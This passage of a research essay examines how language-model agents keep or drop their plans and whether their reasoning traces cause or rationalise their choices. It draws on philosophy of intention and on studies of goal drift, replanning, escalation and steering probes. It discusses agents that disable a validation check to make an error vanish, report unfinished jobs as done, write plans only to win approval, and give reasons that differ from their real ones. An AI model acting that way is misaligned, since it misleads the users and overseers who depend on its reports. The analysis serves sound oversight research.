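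This is far more persistence than Oota and colleagues found, probably because the plans took a different form. A plan written as a running program continues unless someone intervenes, whereas a plan written as ordinary text has an effect only if the model acts on it again at each step. The persistence may therefore be due more to how the plan is set up than to the agent.

More freedom to revise had mixed results. On 20 file-handling tasks, agents completed 13 when nobody could change the running program. When a reviewer could replace the program, they completed 15 or 16 if the reviewer reasoned at length first, and between 10 and 13 if it answered quickly. In two failed runs, the agent had written a replacement that would have worked, but a later revision interrupted that replacement. All of these revisions were made openly, so a change of plan can be open and still be a bad one.

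The number of revisions also depends on the rule for allowing them. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that works with a partner and replans only when the partner does something that contradicts its expectations. It changed plans far less often than agents that replanned at fixed intervals or on other general signals, and earned about as much reward. The method in *PilotRL* (2025) instead updates the plan at every step. On one set of tasks, updating it only every five steps cut the success rate by 14.96 per cent. Because the designers set the rule for replanning in both cases, these counts don't show that the first agent is more committed to its plans than the second.

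A revised plan can work better than the original even when it scores lower against a human-written plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared plans that web agents wrote before and after exploring a website with plans written by people. After one round of replanning, fewer of the agents' steps matched the human plans perfectly (56.1 per cent, down from 60.6), but the agents achieved substantially more of their subgoals.

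Drift is harder to count because, by definition, the agent doesn't announce it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) looks for signs such as an agent reading files for too long or repeating the same action, and then suggests a next step. These signs are useful, but they indicate that an agent is stuck, which can happen even when it is following its plan exactly. An agent can also depart from its plan without getting stuck, as the coding agent did when it edited the database settings. Losing sight of a goal over a long run is a related problem, but it can happen without any written plan.

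The test of correction requires more information than a count of revisions provides. The agent that wrote its test before reading the code did read the code afterward, perhaps to correct its mistake, but Liu and colleagues' order score can't identify a repair because it is the same whatever the agent's reason. The markers in Paglieri and colleagues' system show that a new plan has replaced the old one, but not whether the agent told anyone why. A proper test would collect departures from many plans and sort them by whether the agent then went back and did the missing step, told the user about the change, or carried on and reported the job as finished.

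## When a plan should be kept and when agents drop it

A departure from a plan needs correcting only if the agent had no good reason for it. Keeping a plan that has stopped making sense is no better than dropping one on a whim. Counting departures is therefore of little use without a standard for when to keep a plan.

### Why plans should resist reconsideration

In his 1992 paper on stability, Bratman sorts new information by its effect on a plan. Some information forces a person to reconsider. A traveller who learns that her flight is cancelled, for example, can't go on intending to catch it. Other information, such as a further reason to make the trip, gives her no reason to reconsider. The hard cases fall in between. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and at the door he finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he has enough money. Or suppose he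 hears on the way that a string quartet is also playing. Either piece of news weakens the case for the theatre, but he could still go.

Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, which a person has no reason to stand by once her view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this ignores what it costs to reopen a question. Thinking again takes time, and a person has usually arranged other things around the plan. Let $V_{\text{old}}$ be the value of the theatre, $V_{\text{new}}$ the value of the quartet, and $C$ the cost of reconsidering, including any damage to other plans. Reconsidering is worth it only if

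$$V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}} > C$$

If a friend is waiting in the foyer, $C$ may be large. He could then be right to see the play even though he would have picked the quartet if he had started from scratch.

People can't check the inequality every time, because working out $V_{\text{new}}$ is most of the work of reconsidering. They rely instead on habits of noticing problems and ignoring small surprises, and Bratman judges those habits by their long-run results. If a good habit leads someone to carry on with a plan, carrying on is reasonable even when she would have gained by stopping. Steady habits also have a social benefit, since people go out of their way to meet a friend who rarely cancels.

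This view faces an old objection to rule utilitarianism. J. J. C. Smart argued that if a rule is justified only by its good results, following it when breaking it would plainly do more good is "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman answers by limiting how far a person should rely on habit. When it is obvious to her that she would do better to change course, even allowing for the disadvantages of changing, she has to reconsider, unless she has some special reason to distrust her own judgement.

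For a language model agent, part of $C$ is small, because the program queries the model again before every action anyway and a few hundred extra tokens of reasoning take little compute. But half-finished edits are hard to undo, and a user who has approved one plan and gone home can't adjust to a different one.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which a person gains by having an intention but not by acting on it. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon, whether or not you then drink it. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account hours before the time for drinking.

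You can't get the money by intending to drink the toxin and planning to change your mind once you're paid, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. Perhaps, then, you should accept the day of illness, since a million dollars is well worth it. But by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't change that. You know tonight that you will then have a strong reason not to drink and no reason to do it. The contract forbids outside incentives, such as signing away your fortune if you fail to drink, as well as hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. As midnight approaches, all you can do is keep telling yourself that you will drink the toxin.

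Kavka concludes that people can't form an intention just because they would profit from having it, and that the same is true of beliefs. Intentions depend on reasons for the act, and here all the reasons are for having the intention. Muttering the words doesn't help, because a person can say them without being settled on the act.

A coding agent can be in a similar position. If a user won't let it start until it produces a plan that includes tests, it has a reason to write such a plan. But approval comes before the work, as the million comes before the drinking, so once the agent has approval, the need for it gives the agent no motive to run the tests. The user also has no brain scanner, so she sees only the words, which an agent can produce whether or not it has settled on following the plan.

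Some philosophers think a rational person could win the million. Suppose the money is worth 100 to you and the illness costs 1. Being paid and drinking is then worth 99, being paid without drinking 100, and never forming the intention 0. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the opportunities it opens up. On his rule, you should keep a commitment if you expect to do better by keeping it than if you had never made one. Suppose you promise to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. You may break the promise, because you would have been better off not making it. Suppose instead that you offer 100 dollars for something worth that much to you, and then realise that the owner would have taken 50. You should still pay the 100, because you come out no worse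 than if you had made no offer. In the toxin case, you should drink, because 99 is better than 0, so someone who really reasons this way can form the intention at midnight.

Edward McClennen defended a similar policy of "resolute choice" and argued that Bratman's own theory leads to it. If steady habits are good because they help people coordinate, they should also help you coordinate tonight with yourself tomorrow afternoon. Bratman replies that by the afternoon you will obviously do better not to drink, and he thinks a habit should not override your judgment in exactly that situation. He compares the 99 from drinking with the 100 from not drinking. But this means his rational agent never gets the money. Gauthier's answer has a weakness too, because the 0 in his comparison belongs to a past option that is no longer open. He acknowledges that the baseline need not match any choice still available,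 but it is hard to see why it should matter to someone holding the vial.

Bratman also conjectures that a designer of artificial planners can build in whichever habits work best over the long run, possibly including resolute ones, because the machine doesn't have to justify a habit to itself while also seeing that it should break it. A language model agent fits this description less well than the planners of 1992 did. Training can give the agent steady habits, but partway through a job it can also write out reasons to drop its plan and then act on them.

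### Resolutions and temptation

A tempting option often looks better at the time, so if it were always right to reconsider when a change looked obviously better, nobody could reasonably resist temptation. Bratman returned to this problem in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that he rejected both the view that a person should stick to her earlier plan and the view that she should follow her current ranking of the options. Instead, he proposed, roughly, that she should keep to the plan if she would later be glad she had kept it and sorry if she hadn't. Someone who turns down a third glass of wine before giving a concert will probably be glad afterwards, but someone who drinks the toxin when the money is already in the bank won't be.

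Richard Holton starts from a special kind of intention, which he calls a resolution, that a person makes partly to hold out against inclinations she expects to have later. He thinks weakness of will is being too ready to abandon one's resolutions, whereas philosophers had usually described it as acting against one's judgement of what is best. A person can abandon a resolution without acting against her judgement, because temptation can change her judgement as well as her conduct. A dieter who has resolved to skip dessert may see the menu and decide that today is a reasonable exception. If she then eats the cake, she is following her judgement, but most people would still call her weak-willed. Holton thinks she was wrong to reconsider, because she had made the resolution for moments like this.

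Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, criticises both accounts. He asks how an earlier decision can make it rational for a person to act now if she would drop it on thinking again, since her present perspective is surely the one that counts. He proposes that someone who commits herself expects to be carried along by a story in which she sees the plan through. This idea would be difficult to test on a software agent, whatever its merits as a theory of people.

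Holton's distinction is easier to apply. The coding agent's statement that it would leave the database settings alone could have been a resolution, since changing a setting is a quick way to make an error message disappear. If the agent later finds a setting that would do this and reasons that this case is an exception, it resembles the dieter, even if each sentence of its reasoning looks sensible.

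### Persistent goals and types of commitment

Computer scientists needed conditions precise enough to build into a program. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined a *persistent goal*. An agent $x$ has $p$ as a persistent goal when

$$\text{GOAL}(x, \text{LATER}\, p)\ \wedge\ \text{BEL}(x, \neg p)\ \wedge\ \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x, p) \vee \text{BEL}(x, \Box\neg p),\ \neg\text{GOAL}(x, \text{LATER}\, p)\big)$$

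An agent with a persistent goal wants $p$ to become true and believes that it isn't true yet. It can't drop the goal until it believes either that $p$ is now true or that $p$ never will be ($\Box\neg p$). Cohen and Levesque then defined an intention as a persistent goal of having done something, knowing that one was about to do it.

An agent like this is too stubborn. If the user says that she no longer needs the bug fixed, the agent still can't stop, because the bug is neither fixed nor unfixable. Cohen and Levesque called such commitment fanatical. In a second version, they tied the goal to a further condition $q$, such as the user's still wanting the repair, and let the agent drop the goal if it came to believe that $q$ was false. This removes the fanaticism, but the designer still has to decide what belongs in $q$, and the goal hardly persists if almost anything does.

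The definition also covers only things the agent has yet to bring about. "The settings are unchanged" is true from the start, so it can't be a persistent goal. An agent that edits the settings to fix the bug would therefore break its plan while still persisting in its goal. Combining the two aims into one goal, that the bug be fixed with the settings unchanged, avoids this problem.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff addressed the problem in 1991 for belief-desire-intention systems, which are programs that store an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately. They classified commitments by the conditions under which an agent gives up an intention to bring about $\phi$. The notation $EF\phi$ means that $\phi$ comes about in at least one possible future.

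| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | $\text{BEL}(\phi)$ |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | $\text{BEL}(\phi) \vee \neg\text{BEL}(EF\phi)$ |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | $\text{BEL}(\phi) \vee \neg\text{GOAL}(EF\phi)$ |

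Cohen and Levesque's first definition is close to single-minded commitment. Only the open-minded agent stops when the user changes her mind, provided it adopts her goals. The table doesn't cover how often each agent should check whether its exit condition holds, and checking takes time.

### Bold and cautious agents

In a 1991 experiment, David Kinny and Georgeff measured how much an agent loses by stopping to check its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes worth some number of points appear at random and vanish after a while. The agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished, but planning a route took time, and the world kept changing meanwhile. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, and measured the agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score available.

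A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before planning again, while a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because its plans mostly stayed good and the cautious agent wasted time checking them. When the world changed fast, the cautious agent tended to do better, since it noticed when its target hole disappeared or a better one appeared. Slow planning favoured boldness because each reconsideration took longer. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept their plans by default but responded to particular events, such as the disappearance of the target. This worked better than pressing on blindly, and it is close to what Bratman recommends.

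So no single level of commitment to a plan suits every task. An agent has more reason to reconsider its plan on a busy website or a shared project, which can change between one step and the next, than in a folder of code that changes little unless the agent changes it. It also has more reason to reconsider if it knew little when it planned. An agent that hasn't yet found the cause of a bug, for example, will learn a good deal in its first few steps even if nothing in the folder changes.

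### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether agents hold on to a goal under pressure. The goal came from the system prompt, so these are tests of a given aim and not of a plan that the agent wrote. Each agent managed a simulated share portfolio, with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in it. The shares fell into two groups, one suited to each goal. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the budget that the agent put into the right group when left in peace, and $\phi_e$ the share under test, its drift through action is

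$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

An agent that went from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2.

In one setting, the agents received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of rival funds doing well, none of which directly told them to change goals. The agents ran on four models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for an emissions goal. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was their one and only goal. The higher scores are therefore not purely failures of stability. A human manager with a briefly worded goal and a stack of investor complaints might reasonably wonder whether the goal still stood.

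Drift is harder to excuse in a second setting, where the agents had instructions to pursue profit for a time as a means to cutting emissions later, then switch goals and sell their high-emission shares. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 simulated quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with more than 80,000 tokens of earlier activity. But in the hardest variation it failed to sell many of the high-emission shares it already held, scoring 0.72 out of 1 for drift through inaction. All the models were worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right ones.

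Arike and colleagues also asked each agent at the end to state the goal it was following. Models that drifted more misstated the goal more often. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never misstated it, even in the variation where it had kept so many of the wrong shares, so an agent can apparently report its goal correctly without doing what the goal requires.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues altered the agents' histories. When they replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token of the same length, drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When they cleared the context but left the shares in place, drift no longer rose with the length of the profit phase. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with strings of nonsense, agents that had seen more nonsense did worse, as though they were copying it. Most of the correlations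 here were not statistically significant, and they call the result only suggestive.

These results suggest that the agent keeps doing whatever its record shows it doing. Despite looking steady, this is nearly the opposite of a stable intention, which should have lasted through the profit phase and still guided the agent afterward. Clearing the record helped because it removed the past actions the agent was repeating while keeping the instruction.

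Much newer models still have trouble keeping to what they have established, at least in fiction. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) had models narrate interactive stories based on 100 film synopses while another agent, as the player, tried to upset the plot. For example, if only the guard has a key, the player might claim to have one already. The best model, GPT-5.2, was free of contradictions in 42 per cent of cases after 20 turns. If the risk was the same on every turn, it avoided contradictions on about 96 per cent of turns, since $0.42^{1/20} \approx 0.96$. Very few stories reached all their required plot points within 100 turns. These missed plot points resemble dropped plans more than the contradictions do, because the narrator was supposed to bring them about whatever the player did.

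### Remembering to act later

Plans also fail when the agent doesn't remember them at the right moment. Psychologists call the ability to carry out a delayed intention when its time comes *prospective memory*. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a test of it from research on people. An agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, it chooses how to continue an ordinary activity, such as making breakfast, and decides whether any of its 81 deferred tasks is due. Some tasks are due at a set time, like taking asthma medicine at nine in the evening. Others are due when an event occurs, like booking an appointment when a slot opens, and for some of these the agent has to check its email or another hidden source to learn of the event. During the week, eleven updates cancel, change or reschedule tasks, so the agent has to drop some intentions as well as keep others.

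The score, F1, penalises both missed tasks and tasks done when they weren't due:

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of tasks done on time, $FP$ the number of actions that weren't due, and $FN$ the number of due tasks missed. An agent that did 50 tasks on time, took 20 actions that weren't due and missed 31 due tasks would score about 66 per cent.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models, from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-5.4, in eight set-ups. Their best figure is 65.1 per cent. They describe it in one place as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent and in another as the average for a set-up that let agents turn on periodic reminders to check their sources. A set-up where agents kept a running to-do list came second, with 62.8 per cent and fewer unnecessary actions than its close competitors. Automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes helped agents cope with updates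 but also led them to do many things that weren't due. Even with those reminders, agents completed only 15.8 per cent of the tasks that depended on checking a hidden source, and no other set-up did better.

According to Liu and Gabriel, the agents had not simply forgotten. Set-ups that caught more of the due tasks also tended to act when nothing was due, while more careful set-ups missed due tasks. All the runs used the same simulated week, so another week might give different figures. A coding agent that has said it will run the tests after the patch has an easier task, because it can hardly miss that it has finished the patch. It would find it harder to keep a plan to tell the user if the nightly build failed.

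### When the planned route fails

An agent with a stable intention to reach a goal should keep pursuing it when one way of reaching it fails. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 database questions. Agents had to search a library of 4,450 functions to find the ones they needed. Every question had at least two solutions, typically one function that answered it directly and a combination of others that gave the same result. In the test condition, the program disabled the first function the agent tried to use and returned a plainly worded message that it was disabled, with a suggestion to try another.

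| Model | Correct, nothing disabled | Correct, first route disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

When a route closed, every model lost more than a third of its successes. Larger models answered more questions but didn't lose a smaller share. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Wang and colleagues left out the newest commercial ones because of the cost.

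The agents in the table often failed because they searched badly for another way, rather than out of stubbornness. In 53 to 66 per cent of the failures, the functions needed never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 only the three relevant functions, disabling one did little harm. In a smaller but more worrying group, 12 to 26 per cent of failures, the right function came up in the search but the agent never used it.

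Wang and colleagues also made some questions impossible by supplying only useless functions. Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying until its turns ran out, as a blindly committed agent would. Llama 3.3 stopped much more readily, which looks more like single-minded commitment. But we can't tell from the number of turns alone whether an agent had concluded that it had no way left to answer or had merely stopped trying. An agent that quits early on impossible questions may also quit early on hard ones.

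Researchers also have to decide what counts as recovery. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) includes runs in which an agent has to register hospital patients while things go wrong. Under its coding rules, an agent gets credit if it finds another way to advance the registration, such as taking a patient's name verbally, but none if it only reassures the patient, waits or passes the problem to a person. This is a sensible measure of persistence with the task but not of good judgement, since handing over to a nurse may be the right change of plan.

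### Escalation of commitment

People often invest more in a failing project because they have already invested in it. Organisational researchers call this *escalation of commitment*, and it is a form of excessive stability in decisions about money. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, people playing a company executive gave research money to one of two divisions, learned how it had done, and then divided a second sum. They gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

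Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated this with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had 20 million dollars to divide in the second round. On average, the model gave its chosen division 4.65 million if it had done badly and 14.41 million if it had done well. It gave a failing division slightly more, 5.18 million, when a predecessor had chosen it, so responsibility for the choice slightly reduced the model's investment, whereas it increases people's. As an adviser, the model never supported an executive who wanted to reinvest in a failing division in 500 trials.

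Barkett and colleagues got different results when they changed the social setting. Two copies of the model deliberating as equals escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one was the executive and the other an assistant. In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a struggling division for over twenty years, and it gave that division an average of 69 per cent of a 50-million-dollar budget.

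The last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the executive in the story owned stock options tied to the struggling division, feared for his job and had a child's tuition to pay. Supporting the division might have served his interests, whatever its effect on the company, and the model may simply have been writing the character convincingly. The first result is also open to doubt, because Staw's experiment is famous and a model trained on descriptions of it could have recognised the test. *CogBias* (2026) cites a contrary 2024 finding by Malberg and colleagues that models recommend continuing failing projects when the description mentions sunk costs, even if the expected value favours stopping.

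None of these tests involves the agent's own long project. The model either reads that it made an investment five years ago or makes one in a single reply, so it has no hours of work to lose. The closest case in coding is probably an agent that keeps patching the code to satisfy a faulty test it wrote earlier, as some agents did in the study of given plans by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues. This could be escalation or ordinary trust in a bad test, and the two need different fixes. To distinguish them, one could tell the agent that someone else wrote the test and see whether it abandons the test sooner.

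### One edit with two histories

Suppose the program in the coding example checks every record before saving it, and one line in the database settings can turn this check off. The agent has said it will leave the settings alone. Midway through the job, it turns the check off, and the error disappears.

In one history, the agent has read the rule behind the check and found that it is out of date and rejects good records. The agent promised to leave the settings alone on the assumption that the bug was in the code, but the bug is the outdated rule, so by Bratman's standard the agent should reconsider. In the other history, the check is correctly rejecting bad records that the faulty code produces. Switching it off would hide the error and let those records into the database. The agent has learned nothing that counts against its plan except that the repair is difficult, and a limit on what it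 may touch is supposed to hold in exactly that situation.

The changed line and the final message that the error has gone are identical in both histories, so only the order of events can distinguish them. The record should include the plan, ideally with the reason for each limit in it, and everything the agent read before the edit. The agent at least had grounds for a revision if it first opened the rule and compared it with some good records. It had none if it went straight from a failed test to the settings file, even if it later found that the rule was out of date.

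An agent can have good reason to reconsider its plan and still be wrong to make the edit. The user has arranged her evening around a promise that nobody will touch the database, and $C$ should include that reliance. If the agent can reach her, asking her first takes little effort and avoids most of the damage. The record should therefore also show whether the agent raised the change before making it, mentioned it afterwards or left it out of its report.

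The record should also contain the exact text the model received just before the edit, in case a summary had dropped the line about the settings. If the line was still there, one could rerun the agent from the same point and change only the rule behind the check, so that the rule is out of date in half of the runs and correct in the rest. An agent with the right sort of stability would often propose changing the settings when the rule is out of date, and rarely when it is correct.

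## Whether the stated plan produces the action or rationalizes it

Suppose that, before editing the database settings, the agent opened the rule behind the check, compared it with some good records, wrote that the rule was out of date, and told the user that it now planned to switch the check off. Although this looks like a well-founded revision, the agent may have been about to switch the check off anyway, because doing so makes the error disappear. The comparison may just be the sort of text that usually comes before such an edit.

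### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Calling the agent's text a rationalization can mean that the agent made its choice before writing the text, that the text had no effect on the choice, or that the text gives reasons other than the real ones. One of these claims can be true when another is false, though people often treat them as the same claim.

A judge may reach her verdict in court and write her opinion a week later, and the opinion can still give her actual reasons. Writing it can also affect the decision, since judges sometimes find they can't write an opinion that supports their vote and so change it. A manager who wants to hire a friend may talk himself into it by listing the candidates' merits and leaving out the friendship. The list then influences his decision but hides one of the main reasons for it.

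The claims also need different evidence. To find out when a model made a choice, researchers try to detect the choice before the text is complete. To find out whether the text affected the choice, they edit the text and see whether the choice changes. To check the stated reasons, they change something else that might have influenced the model, such as a hint in the question, and see whether the model mentions it.

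Early studies of reasoning traces mostly used the last two methods. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models biased prompts, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always option A. The models followed the pattern but gave other reasons for their answers. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, paraphrased them or added mistakes. Models often gave the same answer anyway, though this varied greatly by task. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave hints to models trained to reason at length. According to a summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), the models mentioned using a hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases.

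### Removing and contradicting steps

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models on up to six kinds of question, such as whether a film review was positive or how to solve a school maths problem. They had each model reason in steps, then removed one sentence at a time and asked for the answer again. A step is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model reaches the same answer with that step alone. Their score combines the share of steps that are necessary ($Nec$) with the share that are sufficient ($Suf$):

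$$SLRC = Nec \times (1 - Suf)$$

It is close to 1 when the answer depends on the whole chain of steps, and close to 0 when the model can reach the answer without any of them.

| Model | Film reviews: necessary | Film reviews: sufficient | Maths: necessary | Maths: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
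| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it doesn't improve accuracy and its individual steps don't matter. They attribute the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. That is plausible, but they compared finished models that differ in many other ways. They also inferred that xAI's Grok-4 lacked this training partly from its behavior, so Grok-4 can't count as independent support.

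A low necessity score doesn't prove that the text had no effect, because a model may have reached its answer in more than one way. If three sentences each point out something negative in a review, no single one is necessary, even if the model relied on all of them. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has $k$ independent routes to an answer, removing a step disrupts at most one of them, so necessity can be at most $1/k$. They conclude that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1 per cent, would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a film review, which is absurd. But their inequality sets an upper limit on the number of routes, not a lower one. Two complete routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact.

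Kimi-K2.5 solved 96 per cent of the maths problems when it reasoned and 2 per cent when it had to answer directly, yet removing a single step of its reasoning almost never mattered. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding", meaning that the reasoning helps but its particular steps are interchangeable. Part of the gap may arise because Kimi failed to give usable answers when it had to answer directly. This probably happened with film reviews, where it scored 3 per cent although random guessing would score about 50. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation because the score stayed at zero when they specified the format of the answer more strictly.

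Reasoning steps affected the answer more when the question was less obvious. In three models whose answers mostly didn't depend on their steps, removing a step changed the answer 28 to 35 per cent of the time for invented reviews with mixed signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, compared with 3 to 18 per cent for reviews with a single clear signal. Many of the choices in a plan are more like the mixed reviews, so results from easy questions may understate how much an agent's reasoning affects those choices.

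Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, contradicted steps instead of removing them. His program reversed the first step in the reasoning of an agent based on GPT-4o and let the agent write the rest again from there. A second model rated the similarity $S$ between the original answer $a$ and the new one $a^*$, which gives a faithfulness score of

$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*)$$

The answer stayed essentially the same in 92 per cent of general knowledge questions, 96 per cent of science questions and 20 per cent of maths questions. In one case, the agent had to start by denying that people cause climate change, but still gave almost the same answer as before.

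Khanzadeh takes this as proof that much of the reasoning is theatre. However, he also reports that agents often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to their original view. If so, they may have been using the text properly, like someone who finds a mistake in her own notes and crosses it out. The maths result supports this reading, since an agent is more likely to spot a false statement about the climate than a wrong starting point in an unfamiliar calculation. The figures are also rough. The paper mentions 500 questions when describing the experiment, but only 30 traces when discussing the results.

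### Reading a choice before the reasoning begins

If a model chooses before it writes anything, its internal activity might reveal the choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for this in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to choose whether to call a tool. In some tasks one of the available tools suited the user's request, and in others none did or the user had left out necessary information.

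They trained a probe to predict the choice from the model's activity $\mathbf{x}$ at a given point:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x})$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ come from training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Probes like this are commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a random case where the model calls a tool than to a random case where it doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Just before the first token of reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks. Scores dipped early in the trace and recovered by its end. The probe's predictions before and after the reasoning matched more than 80 per cent of the time.

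Esakkiraja and colleagues then tried to change the choice by steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs. They averaged the activity before reasoning in cases where the model went on to call a tool ($\mu_+$) and in cases where it didn't ($\mu_-$). They added the difference to the model's activity $\mathbf{h}$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{v} = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

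A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative one pushes it away. The table shows the share of choices that changed at the highest strength, and each figure is based on 100 examples.

| Model | Tasks | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
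| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A pattern taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect was not just a result of disturbing the model.

The traces usually supported the new choice. For example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the tool only set the volume but that this might be what the user wanted, and it set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the traces, and their labels matched for 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on the When2Call tasks. In 53 of these, the trace contained invented facts, settings or user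 wishes. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering prevented a tool call, the trace more often became long and hesitant. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the trace included doubts about whether the name of the state was also needed, and the model ended by asking the user for more information.

This is strong evidence that a trace can give the wrong reasons for a choice, because the researchers know what they did to change the choice and the trace contains a different explanation. It is weaker evidence about choices that nobody has manipulated.

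The steering result is also weaker evidence that the model chooses before it reasons. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the pattern while the model wrote, so steering may have worked partly by changing the text, which then changed the choice. This would explain why the same steering had more effect on Qwen3-4B when it reasoned first, although a longer reply also gives the pattern more tokens to act on.

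A more basic problem is that a probe may predict a choice the model hasn't yet made. Whether any tool suits the request depends on the prompt, so the probe may detect that the model has recognized a suitable tool and predict the choice from that. Researchers can check for this by comparing the probe with a classifier given only the words of the prompt. If the two predict equally well, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has already decided. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't make this comparison in their main analysis.

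### A choice that forms during the trace

In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B followed a conversation among several people and had to decide whether to stay silent or speak, for instance to correct a wrong fact or define a term. Before the model reasoned, a probe for its decision scored 0.664, and a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631. The difference is well within the margin of error. After the model reasoned, the probe scored 0.976.

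The rise came late, since the probe still did no better than the text-only classifier a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the trace. Mendi and Bent also tested a version of the model that they had trained to decide without reasoning. A probe predicted that version's decision almost perfectly before it answered, with a score of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only classifier. The method can therefore detect an early decision, but it found very little sign of one in the model that reasoned.

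The main result is limited by its sample of 196 short excerpts. With full conversations, the probe slightly outperformed the text-only classifier even before the reasoning began. At the end of the trace, the probe may simply be detecting the conclusion the model has just written. The probe could also outperform a classifier based on word counts because the model's activity captures more about the conversation, even if the model has not yet decided what to do.

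Mendi and Bent found some evidence for that last possibility. They trained a second probe to identify which of five options the conversation called for. Before the reasoning began, the probe was right about half the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and its accuracy fell as the reasoning went on. The model seems to identify the kind of situation first and select an action later.

Esakkiraja and colleagues may still be right about their own models. Models may choose before reasoning more often when the answer is obvious, and it is often easier to tell whether a tool suits a request than when to interrupt a conversation. But a high probe score before the reasoning does not by itself show that the reasoning had no effect on the choice.

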